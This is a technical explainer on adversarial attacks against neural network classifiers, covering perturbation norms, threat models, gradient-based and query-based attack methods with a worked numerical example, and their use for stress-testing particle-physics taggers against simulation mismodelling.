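# Adversarial attacks on neural network classifiers, from images to physics data

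## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change deliberately chosen to make a neural network classify it differently. In the usual illustration, an altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but a network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version an unrelated label, often with a higher score than it gave the correct one. Researchers described the effect in deep image-recognition networks in 2013 and have since reproduced it for speech, text, video, malware and particle detector data.

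Most of the literature comes from computer security, where somebody might profit if a spam filter or a face-recognition gate failed. Physicists use the same methods to test the classifiers that sort collisions at a particle accelerator. Nobody is trying to trick these classifiers, but they learn from simulated collisions, and no simulation is exact. An adversarial example shows how small an error in the inputs could change the classifier's answer.

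### What a classifier computes

A neural network classifier is a function with a fixed structure and a large number of adjustable constants, its weights. The input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, the list contains the 28 × 28 = 784 grey values of one image. For a particle collision, it might contain thirty energies and angles. The first layer forms many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each one through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$ of class $k$.

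Logits can take any value. To turn them into something that behaves like probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which makes every $p_k$ positive and makes them add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, which is also the class with the largest logit. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, a method for testing particle-physics classifiers, start from exactly this arrangement.

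In papers on adversarial examples, the network's "confidence" is the largest $p_k$. The word is slightly misleading, because a value of 0.99 means that one logit is much larger than the others, not that the network is right on 99% of similar inputs. Adversarial examples often get such values for the wrong class.

Every possible input is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. The classifier assigns different classes to different regions, and the surfaces between them are the decision boundaries, where the two largest logits are equal. An adversarial example results from moving a point across a boundary by a step so short that its correct class stays the same.

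### Two gradients

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. With the three probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta J$ (where $\theta$ is all the weights), and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples.

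An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The attack uses the input gradient $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry for each input value. If the entry for some pixel is 3, adding 0.01 to that pixel adds about 0.03 to the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input, takes a similar amount of computation to find this gradient as to find the weight gradient used in training.

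The two gradients differ a good deal in size. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out Higgs-boson collisions. Its training gradient has 42,163 entries, one for each adjustable constant, and its input gradient has 30, one for each measured quantity. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how an attacker can use the input gradient. The attacker starts from a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changes the picture slightly in that direction. Attack algorithms differ in how many of these steps they take and how large each step is.

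### From spam filters to the panda

Misleading inputs are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, traces them to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google used gradients to search for such inputs.

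Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed the effect in deep networks for images. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and found small changes that made it answer "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Deliberately altering handwritten digits by about 0.06 on a similar measure reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%, while random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, left it at 51%. The altered images also fooled networks with a different layer structure and networks trained on different images, which suggests that the errors are not just quirks of individual networks.

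The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a Google network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories. The attack moved every input value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the input gradient. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that step is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet classified the original photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

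The panda is a single example, but the same paper also reports error rates over whole test sets. With changes of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, a deep network that misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of them. A change of 0.25 is much larger than the 0.007 used for the panda, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that a person can still read the digits easily because an MNIST pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink".

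### How small is small?

An attack's perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how far it can change an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input $x'$ as a valid adversarial example of $x$ if the network misclassifies it and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some chosen measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$. This assumes that a change within $\epsilon$ does not alter the true class. Without the limit, replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon would count as a successful attack.

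The measure is nearly always a norm of the difference $\delta = x' - x$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Some work also uses L0, the number of values that differ at all. They can rank the same changes quite differently, as a few made-up changes to a 784-pixel digit show:

| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
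| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add or subtract 0.1 at every pixel | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 |
| Add 0.5 at 100 pixels | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first change is the smallest and the last is the largest under the L-infinity norm, but the last is the smallest under L2. A budget is therefore meaningless unless the norm is stated. It is also hard to interpret without the scale of the inputs, since multiplying all inputs by ten multiplies every L-infinity and L2 distance by ten. This dependence on scale is a nuisance for physics data, where one input may be an energy and the next an angle.

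Norms also match human judgement only roughly. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) gives the example of small shifts and rotations, which have very large norms but which a viewer would hardly notice. Carlini and his co-authors concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined minimum, because a network that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones too.

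Attacks usually respect the permitted range of the inputs as well, so that no pixel becomes blacker than black. Putting the pieces together, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) counts an attack on an input with true label $y$ as successful if it finds a $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \ne y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

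where $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $p$ names the norm.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The condition above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, as in the ostrich example. With only two classes the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error can still matter. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of malware detection, where the only error of interest is a malicious program classified as harmless. Direction also matters when physicists search for a rare signal, because background events are so common that misclassifying a small fraction of them as signal can swamp the real one.

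Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the network's answers, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes only as a label. Grey-box attacks lie in between, but the term's meaning varies. NIST uses it for partial knowledge, such as knowing the network's structure but not its weights, whereas *Deep Latent Defence* takes the most common meaning to be that the attacker doesn't know any defence is in place.

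A network that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold, so Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences under the white-box assumption. The assumption also suits physics because the people who run the attack own the network.

Real attackers often use simpler methods than these. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient calculations.

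### Scoring an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The attack is part of the definition because finding the most damaging change within the budget is intractable for most networks, and researchers have to use the best attack they have. A stronger attack could lower the figure, so a reported robust accuracy of 60% means that the worst-case accuracy is at most 60%. Much of the trouble with defences comes from papers that tested against a weak attack and therefore overestimated robustness.

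The fooling ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under attack. Bechtle and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i') \ne f(x_i)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is now the predicted class and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a physicist can compute a fooling ratio on real collisions, for which no labels exist.

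Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 events, and an attack flips 300 of those 900 answers and none of the rest. The robust accuracy is 60% and the fooling ratio is 30%. If the attack also flips 50 of the 100 wrong answers, the fooling ratio rises to 35%, but in a two-class problem those 50 answers are now correct. Flek and colleagues saw this effect when they attacked MNIST images that their network had misclassified. The attack aimed only to change the network's original answer, and about 80% of the images ended up with the correct label.

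Some papers report a distance instead of a rate. This distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, averaged over inputs. Using it avoids choosing a single budget but makes the search harder.

### Noise, shifted data and poisoned data

Random noise is easily confused with an adversarial change, but the 2013 digits show how different the two are. Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and his co-authors consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look like one that never fails, whereas a deliberate search may find the failure quickly. Classifiers can also respond confidently to pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a digit classifier, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit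 with a probability above one half. These images are not adversarial examples, because there was no original image or right answer to move away from.

Ordinary distribution shift is a second phenomenon related to adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most machine learning has assumed that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. This assumption often fails, for example when a camera ages or a hospital buys a different scanner, and accuracy drops. Such shifts arise independently of the network, whereas an adversarial change follows the network's gradient and usually differs from one input to the next. The gap between simulated and real collisions is a distribution shift, and much of the argument about physics is over whether an unintended shift could do as much damage as a deliberate one.

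Poisoning is tampering with the data a network learns from. NIST distinguishes it from evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a trained network. Adversarial examples belong to evasion. Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion by planting a pattern in the training data and later adding it to inputs.

### Collisions, jets and simulated data

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons inside large detectors that record the particles that come out. Physicists call each recorded collision an event. They also use the word for a single reading in other detectors, such as the light a neutrino produces in the ice of the IceCube observatory at the South Pole.

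Most quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons, turn into a narrow spray of other particles, called a jet, almost at once and never reach the detector themselves. Jet tagging means working out from the jet which kind of particle started it. One of the two tasks in *Shapes are not enough* is jet tagging. A network receives 87 numbers and has to tell whether jets came from a pair of top quarks or a pair of W bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force. The events imitate the 2012 collisions in CMS, one of the collider's main detectors.

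The training examples for a tagger are simulated because a real jet carries no label. The simulation generates random collisions according to the theory of particle interactions, passes the resulting particles through a computer model of the detector, and writes out events in the same format as real ones. The program records which particle it put in, so every simulated event has a label. Physicists train the network on these events and then apply it to real data. If the simulation is slightly wrong, which physicists call mismodelling, the network may learn a feature that exists only in the simulation. Flek and her co-authors point out that the resulting loss of performance is difficult to quantify and may go unnoticed.

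The standard safeguard is to compare simulation with real data in a control region, a selection of events away from the signal sought, where the two should agree. Physicists compare one variable at a time, for instance with a histogram of jet energy from each. These single-variable distributions, called marginal distributions, don't show which values of different variables occur together in the same event. Analysts usually also compare the linear correlations between pairs of variables, but according to Bechtle et al., the checks rarely go much further.

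Any remaining disagreement enters the result as a systematic uncertainty. Statistical error shrinks as events accumulate, but recording ten times as many collisions does not correct an energy calibration that is 1% too high. Analysts estimate such errors source by source, often by shifting one calibration up and down within its known tolerance and repeating the analysis. A large measurement may involve hundreds of these studies.

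Physics papers usually evaluate a tagger by its AUC. A two-class tagger gives each event a score, and the physicist keeps the events above some threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more signal but also more background. The ROC curve plots the fraction of signal kept against the fraction of background kept as the threshold varies, and the AUC is the area under this curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal event scores higher than a randomly chosen background event, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A perturbation that raised every event's score by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged but could move many events over a fixed threshold. An attack can therefore have a large fooling ratio while reducing the AUC only slightly.

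## How is an adversarial example built?

An attacker with full access to the network can either fix a perturbation budget and search within it for the change that raises the loss most, or fix a wrong answer and search for the smallest change that produces it. The fixed-budget search gives a robust accuracy or a fooling ratio, while the smallest-change search gives a distance from the original input. Both use the input gradient, and much of the difference between a weak attack and a strong one comes from how often the attacker recomputes it.

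### The fast gradient sign method

Very close to an input $x$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x, y).$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when $\delta_i$ is $+\epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ wherever it is negative, which gives

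$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method and used it for the panda example. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, however much it affects the loss, because the L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately. Under an L2 budget, the pixels share one limit, so the best step is $\epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, which changes the more influential pixels more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted class $t$ instead of $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula for this version.

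The method needs one gradient per input, so it suits jobs that require millions of adversarial examples. It is often enough to break an undefended network. In 2014, Goodfellow's group attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and inputs whose standard deviation was about 0.5, the network misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

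A larger budget does not help much, though. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports ImageNet measurements by Kurakin and colleagues in which the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The linear approximation holds only near the starting point. Farther away, the gradient may point in a different direction, and a single long step cannot adjust to the change.

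### A worked example

A logistic classifier is small enough to attack by hand. It has two classes and one logit, $z = w \cdot x + b$, and the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For example, a classifier with weights $w = (1.5, -2.0, 0.5)$ and bias $b = 0$ receives the input $x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.2)$, whose true class is 1. The logit is $0.9 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8$ and the probability is 0.69, so the classifier correctly predicts class 1.

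For a class-1 input, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-(1-p)\,w$, which is $(-0.47, 0.62, -0.16)$ here. Its signs are $(-, +, -)$, so one sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ lowers the first and third values by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25.

| | Input | Logit | Probability of class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Sign step, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | (0.35, 0.35, −0.05) | −0.2 | 0.45 |
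| Smallest change in L-infinity | (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Smallest change in L2 | (0.42, 0.35, 0.14) | 0 | 0.50 |

The sign step flips the answer, but it is larger than necessary. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction lowers the logit by $\epsilon(1.5 + 2.0 + 0.5) = 4\epsilon$, so an L-infinity change of $0.8/4 = 0.2$ is enough to reach the decision boundary. In L2, the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary and has length $0.8/\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.0^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.31$. Moving any further along either path flips the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign step is the exact worst case for a logistic classifier, because the classifier is linear up to the final conversion to a probability.

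The third value in the sign step's result is negative, which no detector could have recorded if that input were an energy. The standard remedy, described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is to clip each altered value to its valid range. Clipping the third value to zero gives a logit of −0.175, so the attack still succeeds. Physical measurements impose other limits too, and physicists have begun to replace the single $\epsilon$ with a separate limit for each input based on its measurement error, as Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) do in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*.

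### Projected gradient descent

The obvious improvement on one long step is to take many short ones and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into the standard fixed-budget attack. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

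where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, projecting just means clipping each value to the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and then to the valid range of the inputs if there is one. The attack climbs the loss, so it is really an ascent. The name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.

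In the worked example, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first two steps lead to (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The third leads to (0.3, 0.4, −0.1), which is outside the budget because it is 0.3 from the start, so the projection moves it back to (0.35, 0.35, −0.05). The single sign step reached the same point. Recomputing the gradient doesn't help here because a logistic classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network the signs change along the way, so recomputing the gradient at each step corrects the direction.

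Gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore start each run from a random point inside the perturbation budget and repeat the run several times. An input counts as correctly classified only if no run changes the classifier's answer. The steps should also be large and numerous enough to cover a distance of $2\epsilon$, since a run that starts near one face of the allowed box may have to reach the opposite one.

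How much the extra work matters is visible in their MNIST results. A network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% after one sign step with $\epsilon = 0.3$. They then attacked a network of the same design that they had trained on attacked digits, with steps of 0.01:

| Attack on the trained-to-resist network | Steps | Runs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
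| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Forty steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, less than the 0.6 between opposite faces of the allowed box, so some of the gain from 100 steps may come from letting each run travel far enough to cross it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the single sign step fell much further short of the multi-step attacks. It left the equivalent network with 56.1% accuracy, compared with 50.0% after seven steps of size 2 and 45.8% after twenty steps. Testing that network with the sign method alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

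Mądry's group also tested whether more restarts would keep finding higher losses. They attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended about as far apart as two points picked at random from the box, but their final losses were nearly all alike, with no extreme outliers. The group therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than projected gradient descent, though they grant that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture also assumes that the network's gradients are informative, and some defences break this assumption.

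The attack suits questions with a fixed tolerance, such as how many answers change if every input may be off by up to $\epsilon$. It doesn't favor smaller changes within that tolerance, so its adversarial examples tend to use nearly all of it, even when a much smaller change would have fooled the classifier.

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the other problem in 2013. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, find the $r$ that

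$$\text{minimises } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d.$$

The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly, because the label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimised $c\,|r| + J(x+r, l)$. A larger $c$ keeps the change smaller but may leave the label as it was. They solved the problem for different values of $c$ using L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimisation algorithm that can keep pixels within bounds. This would find the smallest change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural network losses aren't, so the result is only an upper bound on the smallest change.

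The method is also slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it at over 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, using a 2015 laptop. Their own algorithm took 1.1 seconds, and the fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds.

DeepFool starts from the fact that the smallest change has an exact formula when the classifier is linear. For two classes separated by $f(x) = w \cdot x + b = 0$, it is the perpendicular step to the boundary,

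$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

In the worked example, this is $-(0.8/6.5) \times (1.5, -2.0, 0.5) = (-0.18, 0.25, -0.06)$, which gives the last row of the table and the distance of 0.31. For a deep network, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, there are several boundaries, so at each step the algorithm estimates the distance to each one and steps toward the nearest. The estimate for class $k$ is the score difference between class $k$ and the original class, divided by the length of the corresponding gradient difference. The run tends to end exactly on a boundary, so DeepFool enlarges the final change by 2% to push the point across. In the worked example, that leaves a logit of −0.016.

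On GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, against 4.7% for the sign method with the smallest $\epsilon$ that fooled 90% of images. Part of that gap arises because the sign method is designed for the L-infinity norm, and its steps can be large in L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give update rules for other norms, and the L-infinity version applied to the worked example returns 0.2. They note that the algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum. DeepFool is useful for measuring roughly how far each of many inputs lies from the decision boundary. It doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong class the network outputs, and its results barely cross the boundary.

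### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the penalty method and compared seven penalties. They combined each with three ways of keeping pixels in range and tested every combination on 1,000 test instances. The worst penalty was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had used, and its average change was about three times as large as the best penalty's.

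They attribute this to the softmax. When the network strongly favours the correct class, the target class has a probability near zero, and small changes to the input hardly affect it. For one of the weak penalties, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of $c$ can balance distance against misclassification throughout such a search. A value large enough to start the search later makes the misclassification term far outweigh distance. Penalties based on logits work better because logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version.

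The penalty they settled on therefore compares logits directly:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the margin by which the strongest other class beats the target class $t$. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the penalty stops falling and only the distance term can still be reduced. With $\kappa = 0$, the search stops at the decision boundary, while a larger $\kappa$ requires the target to win by a wider margin. The constant $c$ multiplies the penalty, whereas Szegedy's group applied it to the distance.

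In the worked example, the margin is the logit $z$, and as long as $z$ is positive, the best change for a given $c$ is $-c\,w/2$, which leaves a logit of $0.8 - 3.25c$. With $c = 0.1$ the logit is still 0.475 and the attack fails. At $c = 0.246$ the logit reaches zero, and the change is the one DeepFool found. Larger values of $c$ lead to the same point, because the penalty becomes zero at the boundary. In a deep network, however, larger values give worse results, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that works, with 20 rounds of bisection and up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. With $\kappa = 1$, the adversarial example must have a logit of −1, which takes an L2 change of 0.71 instead of 0.31.

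To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh u + 1)$ and optimise over $u$, which can take any value. Writing an energy as an exponential would keep it positive in the same way. They then round each pixel to a whole number on the 0–255 scale. The changes are small enough that rounding can undo the attack, so they adjust pixels one at a time to restore it when needed. Variants of the attack minimise the largest change to any pixel or the number of pixels changed.

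Their 2016 comparison gives success rates for a target class picked at random from the wrong ones. Success here means reaching the target with a change of any size. The mean L-infinity change over the successes is in brackets, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sign step | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
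| Carlini-Wagner | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

On ImageNet, a change of 0.006 is about one and a half levels of an 8-bit pixel. A single sign step of any length almost never produces a chosen class among a thousand, although it easily produces some wrong answer. Most of the improvement comes from repeating the step, and the more elaborate optimisation adds comparatively little under this norm. The abstract's claim that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones is slightly too strong, because for the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, repeated sign steps needed a change of about 0.008 and the new attack needed about 0.009.

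The gain is larger under L2. DeepFool's average distance was 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, while Carlini and Wagner reached 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 when they also targeted the easiest class. DeepFool had thus overstated the distance to the boundary by a factor of 1.5 to 5, and the newer figures may not be the true minimum either. Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

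The Carlini-Wagner attack is the better choice when the size of the change is the result being measured. For this reason, the 2026 physics paper by Flek and colleagues uses both this attack and projected gradient descent. Its Carlini-Wagner variant measures each change in units of the input's measurement error and penalises large changes, while its version of projected gradient descent only has to keep changes within a limit.

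### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers testing a defence could choose from several attacks, but poorly chosen settings could make any of them weak. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Croce and Hein blamed unreliable results in particular on running projected gradient descent with a fixed step size and on using too few kinds of attack. To address this, they built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune.

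Two of the four are versions of APGD, or Auto-PGD, which is projected gradient descent with momentum and an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and if not, halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs the "difference of logits ratio",

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

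where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The denominator removes the effect of scale. Suppose an input of the first class has logits 8, 5 and 2. The ratio is $-3/6 = -0.5$, and it remains −0.5 if the network multiplies all its logits by 100. The answers would be the same too, but the cross-entropy gradient would not survive. With logits of 800, 500 and 200, the probability of the first class is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and an attack that follows it goes nowhere.

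The third member, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly steps to a linear approximation of the boundary, but it also pulls the point back towards the original input. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps an alteration only if it makes the network's scores worse.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 50 images survive both, the robust accuracy against the pair is 50%, which neither attack would have shown alone. AutoAttack became a standard test mainly because users don't have to choose the attack settings. Two groups that run it with the same budget on the same images get comparable figures, and neither can overstate a defence's robustness by picking a bad step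 size. One of the four attacks, Square, uses random search, which should not beat an attack that follows correct gradients. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

AutoAttack is not designed around any particular defence, so it can miss weaknesses, and a defence that passes it still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. It also takes a lot of computation, and the 2022 paper presents its minimum-margin attack as a faster alternative. A more basic problem in physics is that many classifiers only separate signal from background. With two classes there is no third-largest logit, so the ratio above is undefined.

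### Transfer from a substitute network

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can build an example against a different network and hope that it also fools the target, an effect known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2013 with altered digits. They made a set against each of six classifiers, with just enough distortion to fool that one, and tested it on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Digits made against a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units 6.6% of the time, and digits made against the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. These rates are modest, but Gaussian noise with a larger distortion caused no errors on either network.

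Larger changes transfer more readily. Goodfellow's group averaged the predictions of twelve networks and attacked this ensemble with $\epsilon = 0.25$. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against only one. Different kinds of model also tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a classifier with no hidden layers both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and his co-authors infer that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, although a comparison model that is not built from linear parts still agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

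The worked example shows why a larger change can be useful. Suppose that a second classifier, trained on other data, has the weights (1.4, −1.8, 0.6). It gives the original input a logit of 0.78, almost the same as the first classifier's. The smallest L2 change that fools the first classifier lowers the second one's logit to 0.04, so its answer is still correct. The longer sign step lowers it to −0.17 and fools both. An example well beyond one network's boundary is more likely to lie beyond another's, which is why $\kappa$ is useful in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

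The network used to make the adversarial images matters at least as much as the step. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with images made on different networks. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% when the attack used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% with images made on a separately trained copy of the same resistant network, and only to 86.0% with images made on a copy with ordinary training.

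An attacker without a suitable copy of the target network can train a substitute. The attacker submits inputs to the target, records the outputs, trains the substitute on those pairs, and attacks it with any of the gradient methods. Because earlier work had done this, Carlini and Wagner consider it realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the network.

### Attacks that only query the network

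Some attacks work directly from the target's responses, without a substitute. If the network returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one input at a time. In the worked example, raising the first value by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.015, so the first weight is 1.5. Four queries, one at the original input and one for each nudged value, recover all three weights. The number of queries grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes more than a quarter of a million queries, and an attack with forty steps would need over ten million. Practical methods nudge many values at once in random directions or, like Square, skip the gradient and keep whichever random changes help. A typical event classifier has only about thirty inputs, so even nudging them one at a time takes few queries.

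If the network returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label, such as (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), which has a logit of −1.2 in the worked example. The attacker tests the midpoint of the line between this input and the original, keeps the half on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing point to within a thousandth of the line's length. It is at (0.4, 0.42, 0.48), an L2 distance of 0.47 from the original, whereas the shortest distance to the boundary is 0.31. To get closer, the attacker tests nearby points to find the boundary's direction, moves along it towards the original, and repeats the midpoint search. The attack takes many queries, but hiding the scores does not prevent it.

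### One change for every input, and changes in the physical world

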